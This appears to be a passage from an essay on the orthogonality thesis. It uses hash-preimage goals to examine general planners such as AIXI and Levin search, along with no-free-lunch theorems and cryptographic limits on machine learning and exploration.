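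By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals. An agent seeking a preimage usually ends up with a warehouse full of computers, which seems to prove the sceptic right.

But the test should include starting positions that make the goal achievable. The agent could start out:

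- with the right text in a locked drawer
- with a list of a billion texts, one of which is right
- just after somebody publishes a fast way to invert SHA-256.

In each case, a competent preimage-seeker would end up with the same text. An agent that wanted computers for their own sake would have no reason to look for it. We could also offer each agent the text in exchange for all its computers. The preimage-seeker would accept if it could check the text first, and the agent that wanted computers would refuse.

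An agent's past actions never settle what it wants, so it is important to ask what it would do in other cases. Armstrong points out in the draft that any agent that makes a finite number of decisions can be seen as maximising some utility function, a rule that scores each outcome. Anyone could invent a rule that gives the highest score to exactly what the agent did. Another commenter on the draft suggests a better test: whether describing the agent as a maximiser gives a much shorter account of its preferences. "It wants a text with this hash" does well on that test, since this one short sentence predicts the agent's behaviour in all of the cases above.

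The sceptic has a point about the apples. An agent can't end up with a number of apples that is both even and odd, whatever its starting position, and no trade brings it closer. Once the agent understands this, the goal can't affect its choices, so on a behavioural account it doesn't have the goal. It probably doesn't have the goal on Bostrom's account either, if having a goal requires the goal to play some part in decisions. A preimage goal can affect an agent's choices, so an agent can have one on both accounts.

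Relying on behaviour can make different goals hard to tell apart, though. Suppose two agents want preimages of different 256-bit hashes, each chosen by rolling dice. They would study the same function, buy the same chips and perhaps even try the same texts in the same order. The main difference would be which hash each agent compared its results with.

They would have little reason to fight, either. Comparing a hash with two targets takes hardly more work than comparing it with one, so they could pool their computers and each would benefit from every try. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser could not share wire this way, because wire made into a paperclip is no longer available for staples.

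There are 2²⁵⁶ such goals, and they all count as different under the orthogonality thesis. But someone who watched the agents for a century would probably see them all behave the same way. To tell two of them apart, the observer would have to inspect their internals or offer them a text that only one of them wants. A designer who had built one such agent could make any of the others by changing at most 256 bits, so it is easy to combine high intelligence with any of these goals.

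## What hard goals mean for an agent with a general planner

A designer can turn one preimage-seeker into another by changing only the target in its memory. One argument for the orthogonality thesis extends this to every goal. The designer builds a planner, the part of an agent that searches for actions that score well on a given objective, and then inserts any objective they choose. Armstrong says the thesis is "trivially true" if programmers write the objective into the machine this way. He doesn't rely on this argument alone, because humans and neural networks have no separate objective that a designer could swap.

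### Planners with unlimited computing power

The clearest example is AIXI. At each step it receives an observation and a reward, and it wants only to collect as much reward as possible. To choose an action, it does the following:

1. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and discards those that conflict with what it has seen.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight, which halves with every extra bit of length.
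3. It works out the average reward of every possible plan, using those weights.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan.

None of these steps depends on what the reward is for, so a designer can attach it to paperclips, happiness or anything else measurable, and AIXI will pursue it the same way. If the goal were a text with a given SHA-256 hash, AIXI would work out what earned the reward, then simulate every candidate text and submit one that passed. This would take about 2²⁵⁶ tries, a finite number that AIXI could get through because its computing power is unlimited.

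Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can carry out all four steps. AIXI-tl is a computable version that does better than any other agent limited to time t and space l. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives AIXI-tl's computing time as about t × 2ˡ, which is far too long to run even when l = 1,000.

Armstrong gets from these agents to ones that could exist by imagining a super-agent with AIXI's resources that designs a limited agent to achieve its goal in our world. If the goal is to find a preimage, the super-agent would find it and store it in the limited agent's memory, so the limited agent would succeed without planning anything. If someone chooses the target by rolling dice after the design is finished, the super-agent can give the limited agent only a method for finding the preimage. It would find the best method, which is brute force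 if SHA-256 has no shortcut.

### Planners with limited computing power

Yudkowsky also starts from agents with enormous computing power. Researchers have written formulas for several, including some that can reason about changing themselves, and "all the specifications have a free choice of utility function". As of 2017, the most advanced of these took time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who expects every AI to end up valuing all sapient life must therefore hold the odd belief that researchers can make such a procedure efficient when it is used to find policies that protect sapient life, but not when it is used to find policies that make the most paperclips.

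Hash goals show that a goal can be achievable with unlimited computing power but not with limited computing power. AIXI could find a preimage as surely as it could make a paperclip, while an agent with physically available resources could apparently make only the paperclip. An unlimited planner that works for every objective is therefore weak evidence that a limited one can succeed at any given objective.

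Cryptography also gives a general limit. Suppose an efficient planner accepts any quick program that scores texts as 0 or 1, and always returns a text that scores 1 if there is one. Let f be a one-way function. We choose a random x, compute y = f(x), and give the planner this objective:

score 1 if f(text) = y, and 0 otherwise.

The planner can evaluate the objective on any text by computing f once. A score of 1 is possible, because x scores 1. An efficient planner that always found such a text would invert f efficiently, which contradicts the assumption that f is one-way. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient planner succeeds on every objective it can evaluate. An efficient planner can't guarantee half of the best available score either, since the best score is 1 and it would get 0 on nearly all of these objectives.

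A designer could still insert the objective. The planner would accept it, rank its options and probably fail, as any other planner would. A more serious worry for the argument is that a limited planner might make paperclips well only because it uses tricks specific to that goal. If so, swapping the objective would produce a much worse agent than one designed for the new goal from the start. Levin's universal search partly answers that worry.

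### Levin's universal search

Levin published the method in 1973. An earlier section described a version that picks programs at random. The standard version runs all programs side by side and gives a program of l bits a 2⁻ˡ share of the computing time. The search checks whether each output is a preimage of the target and stops at the first one that is.

The shares must add up to no more than the whole, which they do if no program is the beginning of another. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 would get shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

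Now let p be the fastest program for inverting the function on a particular target, and suppose that running p and checking its answer takes T steps. Since p gets a share 2⁻ˡ of the time, it has had T steps once the whole search has taken

2ˡ × T

steps. By then the search has either stopped at p's answer or found another one sooner. The factor 2ˡ is the same as for the random version, and it doesn't grow with the problem.

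Hutter describes an even simpler variant, which puts the programs in a list and runs them one step at a time in the order

1 2 1 3 1 2 1 4 1 2 1 3 1 2 1 5 …

The simple variant of universal search gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every fourth and program 3 every eighth. If program k needs T steps, the variant needs at most 2ᵏ × T + 2ᵏ⁻¹. The list includes a program that carries out a cleverer universal search. The simple variant runs that program too, so it is slower than the cleverer search by only a constant factor.

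In practice the factor is enormous. Suppose the best program takes 1,000 steps and the computer performs a million steps a second, so the program alone would finish in a thousandth of a second. If the program is 20 bits long, Levin search takes about 17 minutes. If it is 100 bits long, about twelve typed characters, the search takes 4 × 10¹⁹ years. A program of 1,000 typed characters has 8,000 bits, and the factor, 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, has 2,409 digits.

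Levin search can easily be slower than brute force on a single 256-bit hash, because brute force is only one of the programs it runs and gets a small share of the time. A sensible designer would set aside half the computer for brute force, which would then take at most twice as long as it would on the whole computer. Running Levin search on the other half would help if the preimage had a short description. For example, if the target were the hash of a million zeros and a 40-bit program could print them, Levin search would find them after roughly 2⁶⁰ steps. Trying texts in order of length would almost certainly take about 2²⁵⁶ tries. Hutter notes that researchers have applied Levin search successfully when they used it carefully.

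### Hutter's algorithm

Levin search works only if the agent can check an answer quickly. Hutter's algorithm handles any well-defined problem, including those with no quick check, by looking for proofs. The user supplies a correct but possibly very slow program. The algorithm then divides its time among three tasks:

- 10% goes to listing proofs and picking out those that show some other program always gives the same answers within a stated time bound
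- 10% goes to calculating those time bounds for the input at hand
- 80% goes to running whichever program currently has the lowest bound.

It runs that program for 1 step, then 2, then 4, and so on, restarting it each time. If the program needs t steps, these attempts take at most 4t steps together. They get only 80% of the time, so the overall total is at most 5t steps.

For large enough inputs, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the best time bound that anyone could prove for a correct program, provided the bound itself is quick to compute. His example is matrix multiplication. In 2002 nobody knew whether two n-by-n matrices could be multiplied in n² log n steps, but Hutter could promise that his algorithm would be nearly as fast as any provably correct method, even an undiscovered one, as long as a proof of its speed existed.

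The catch is an additive delay while the algorithm looks for the right proof. If the proof is l bits long, the delay is about

40 × 2ˡ⁺¹ × (a constant times l²).

Hutter calls the bounds on his constants "tremendous". For SHA-256, the algorithm would in effect run brute force the whole time unless a shortcut had a proof shorter than about 240 bits, or thirty typed characters. It could also miss a good shortcut whose speed nobody can prove. The estimated running time of the number field sieve, for example, depends partly on unproved assumptions.

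### How close this comes to the strong form

Levin search is a planner that takes the objective as an input. For every pass-or-fail objective with a quick test, easy or hard, its running time is within a constant factor of the fastest program's. A planner therefore doesn't need a special design for each goal to be near-optimal in this sense. Levin search succeeds in polynomial time on easy objectives, but on hard ones neither it nor any other program does.

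An agent with a general planner comes close to fitting the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The payment test gives the result the strong form requires, because the planner's search takes the objective as input and doesn't depend on why anyone wants it. A copy of the agent that wants a preimage for its own sake runs the same programs in the same order as a copy that wants one for the aliens' money.

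But the guarantee is much weaker than defenders of the orthogonality thesis need. Yudkowsky suggested counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be 95% as efficient as other agents, and being 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ times slower falls far short of that. The forum post *what are the no free lunch theorems* quotes the alignment researcher David Dalrymple's point that brute force is already optimal under worst-case assumptions, so optimality of that kind is too easy to be interesting. Much the same could be said of optimality up to a factor of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰.

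The guarantee also covers only problems where the planner can discard a text that fails the test and lose nothing but time. A bad policy can do damage that the planner can't undo, such as burning down the paperclip factory. Hutter lists reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by acting, among the problems that Levin search can't handle.

### No-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to imply a much worse limit on general planners. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the original version in 1997. It shows that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible objective on a finite set of options, with each objective weighted equally. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) explains that a method that moves towards higher scores therefore finds the maximum no faster,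 on average, than one that moves towards lower scores.

For example, suppose one of four closed boxes contains a prize, and the prize is equally likely to be in any of them. An agent that never opens the same box twice needs 2.5 tries on average, whatever order it chooses. Search order also makes no difference on average whenever every way of shuffling the scores among the options gives an equally likely objective.

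*Orthogonality is expensive* attributes the difficulty of serving every goal to these theorems. But the theorems average over objectives that hardly any agent could have. A pass-or-fail rule for 256-bit texts must assign "pass" or "fail" to each of 2²⁵⁶ texts. Almost all such rules follow no pattern, so writing one down takes about 2²⁵⁶ bits. Armstrong excludes goals that take five planets' worth of material to describe, and these rules would take far more.

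A hash goal can be stated in one line, and the planner can read the function's algorithm instead of only seeing scores. The theorems therefore don't apply to it and don't explain why it is hard. Hash goals show that some objectives are hard even when they are short enough to write down.

Everitt and colleagues give simple objectives more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of description. Some methods then do better than others on average, which is called a free lunch. But the free lunch is small, since no computable method can do much better than random guessing, as measured by the average number of options it tries before finding the best one.

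A rough calculation shows why. Suppose there are 2ⁿ options and exactly one passes. Describing that objective takes about n bits to name the option, plus some constant c, so its weight is about 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾. The 2ⁿ objectives like this have a total weight of about 2⁻ᶜ, which doesn't shrink as n grows. A method that sees only scores must try about half of the options, on average, to find the right one. This family alone therefore raises the average number of tries to at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

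### A hash lock in the Legg–Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter turn their definition of intelligence into a formula that also favours simplicity. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum is over every computable environment μ that pays out a total reward of at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so one that takes an extra bit to describe counts half as much. The goal is part of the environment, which decides what to reward.

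One of these environments is a hash lock. It picks a random 256-bit text, shows the agent the text's SHA-256 hash, and gives a reward of 1 if the agent replies with a preimage. The text is new each time, so an agent gains almost nothing from built-in answers. If describing the lock takes k bits, it contributes at most 2⁻ᵏ to the sum. An agent with unlimited computing power could get all of that, but an agent limited to physically available resources would get practically nothing, unless there is a shortcut for inverting SHA-256. The lock therefore lowers the limited agent's highest possible score by almost 2⁻ᵏ.

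If the program for the lock is 5,000 bits long, the loss is only about 1 part in 10¹⁵⁰⁵. But we can put the same lock in front of any other environment, so that the agent earns nothing until it opens the lock and can then carry on as usual. If adding the lock takes c bits, each locked environment has about 2⁻ᶜ times the weight of the original. Efficient agents lose nearly all the reward available in the locked copies, even when the original environment is very easy.

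Legg and Hutter distinguish the complexity of an environment from its difficulty. Their example is a complicated world that gives full reward whatever the agent does. A hash lock is the opposite, a simple world in which almost nothing the agent does earns a reward. They consider a problem hard if its simplest good solution is complex. By that measure the lock is easy, because a brute-force search that opens it takes only a few lines to write. The search is far too slow, but the measure doesn't include running time.

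They suggest replacing K with a measure that counts running time as well as length, mainly because nobody can compute K. This wouldn't remove the locks, which would still count as simple because running one takes only two hashes, one to set the target and one to check the reply.

Legg and Hutter reply to critics that the no-free-lunch theorems don't limit Υ, because Υ doesn't weight environments equally. They allow that some other theorem might limit the intelligence of computable agents, but in 2007 they knew of none. If one-way functions exist, the hash lock limits efficient agents. It doesn't limit computable agents in general, because brute force is computable and eventually opens every lock. It still seems right to count this as a limit on intelligence, since Legg and Hutter say that agents would surely be more intelligent if a breakthrough allowed them to solve some hard NP problems.

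### Limits on learning

So far the planner has known its objective. Usually an agent also has to learn how the world works, and cryptography limits that too.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) cites results showing that a preference for simple explanations is enough for learning if the data are simple. These results concern how much data a learner needs and assume it has unlimited computing time. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant show that an efficient learner can fail even when the data are simple.

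Their argument treats an eavesdropper as a student. In the toy version of RSA described earlier, the eavesdropper can choose 5, calculate 26, and write down "26 comes from 5" as an example of the function in reverse. She can make as many such examples as she likes. The rule behind them is short, because the owner of the secret exponent can apply it quickly. If she could learn the rule from her examples in a reasonable time, she could read the owner's messages. (With the toy version, she can simply try every number, but with a 617-digit product she can't.)

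Kearns and Valiant refine this into results about three very simple kinds of rule: logical formulas, machines with a fixed number of internal states that read their input once, and a simplified type of neural network. An efficient method for learning any of these from examples would break RSA and factor a large family of numbers. This holds even if the learner does only slightly better than guessing, and whatever form its hypothesis takes. Angluin's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* extends such limits on learning logical formulas and several other kinds of rule to learners that can choose which examples to ask about.

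These results depend on RSA and related assumptions. Quantum computers would break those assumptions, and the unnamed weaknesses of December 2026 may affect them. Kearns and Valiant also cite an earlier result by Oded Goldreich and colleagues that assumes only that one-way functions exist. If they do, no efficient method can learn every rule that has a small circuit.

### Limits on exploration

Machine learning often works well in practice, so an agent might seldom meet a rule that is hard to learn. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) therefore ask whether acting can be hard even when prediction is easy. In their setting, the agent sees complicated observations, such as camera images, that depend on a small number of hidden states, such as which room it is in. It has to learn how to reach every reachable state.

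Their simplest example has two hidden states, 0 and 1. Each episode starts in one of them at random. The agent sees an observation, either stays or switches, then sees a second observation. To finish in state 0 every time, it has to know where it started. Each observation contains the encrypted state and a clue that combines the state with a very noisy fact about a secret key.

Suppose each noisy fact is right 51% of the time. A learner that gets labels saying which state it was in can subtract the state from the clue, which leaves a fact about the key that is right 51% of the time. An explorer has no labels, but it can compare the two clues from one episode. This cancels the unknown state but combines the noise from both clues, so the result is right only 50.02% of the time. Golowich and colleagues assume that the difficulty of finding the key grows faster than any polynomial as the noise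 approaches 50%. If so, exploring takes more computation than predicting.

In this example, an agent acting at random still reaches each state half the time, so the full proof uses longer episodes in which random actions rarely get far. For any power k chosen in advance, the researchers construct a family of worlds in which exploration takes longer than prediction by at least n^k, where n is the problem's size.

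Another result is closer to a preimage goal. If strong enough ciphers exist, some worlds have short, simple optimal policies that no efficient agent can find, even if something else solves its prediction problems. Someone who knew the key could write the policy down, much as someone who knows a function's trapdoor can invert it.

Exploration is no harder than prediction if actions always have the same effect, if each episode has only one step, or if the agent inherits data from somebody who has already explored. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, identify a stronger kind of prediction, about pairs of observations, that is necessary and sufficient for exploring worlds like these, under a mild condition. If the agent can return to any situation it has already seen, ordinary prediction is enough. In a broader class of worlds, ordinary prediction isn't enough even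 with that ability, provided certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies methods for training a language model further by rewarding good answers, where the method uses the model only by sampling answers from it. Such a method needs at least roughly as many samples as it would take to get a good answer from the original model by chance, up to a limit set by how far training may move the model. Even a method that needs few rewards still needs this many samples. The proof doesn't assume that one-way functions exist. A model that could invert SHA-256 only by guessing at random would be an extreme case, since about one in 2²⁵⁶ samples would be right.

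*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) describes two earlier papers which show, assuming a randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that agents need more than polynomial time in certain worlds where the value of each action follows a simple formula. The randomised version is false too, because any ordinary algorithm that refutes the original also refutes it. The published proofs therefore no longer establish that these worlds are hard to learn. They may still be hard, and a weaker assumption about 3-SAT might be enough to prove a similar result.

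These limits apply to an agent whatever its reasons for seeking the reward, so they don't count against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. But they mean the planner-plus-objective argument gives less reason to hope that a good enough planner will succeed at any simple task.

### How common hard goals are

The share of goals that are as hard as finding a preimage depends almost entirely on how we count them.

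If we count every pass-or-fail rule for 256-bit texts equally, nearly every rule passes about half the texts, so an agent that guesses at random succeeds in about two tries. English's *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* makes the general point that success is easy when the scores have no pattern. Rules that pass only one text are extremely rare. Even with 10-bit texts, only 1,024 of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules pass exactly one.

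If we instead give more weight to goals with shorter descriptions, hard goals have a definite share, because adding a hash lock to an easy goal takes c extra bits. Locked goals then have at least about 2⁻ᶜ times the weight of easy ones. But c depends on the language. Bennett similarly objects that AIXI's performance depends on the choice of universal machine. We could design a language in which the first ten bits of every description choose between no lock and 1,023 different locks. Locked goals would then have 1,023 times the weight of unlocked ones.

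Legg and Hutter expect reasonable machines to agree fairly closely, which would exclude a language built for the purpose. They justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Without it, there is no obvious reason to favor short goals over, say, goals that somebody actually has.

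| How we count | Share of hard goals |
|---|---|
| Every pass-or-fail rule for 256-bit texts equally | Almost none |
| By length, in an ordinary programming language | Above zero, but possibly tiny |
| By length, in a language with built-in locks | As close to all of them as the designer likes |
| Goals that people actually pursue | Probably few, apart from codebreaking |

Together, all the preimage goals for SHA-256 have about as much weight as the single instruction "find a text with this hash". Specifying a target takes 256 bits, which divides the weight of each goal by 2²⁵⁶. Counting the goals one at a time would ignore this and make them look very common, since SHA-256 alone has 2²⁵⁶ possible targets.
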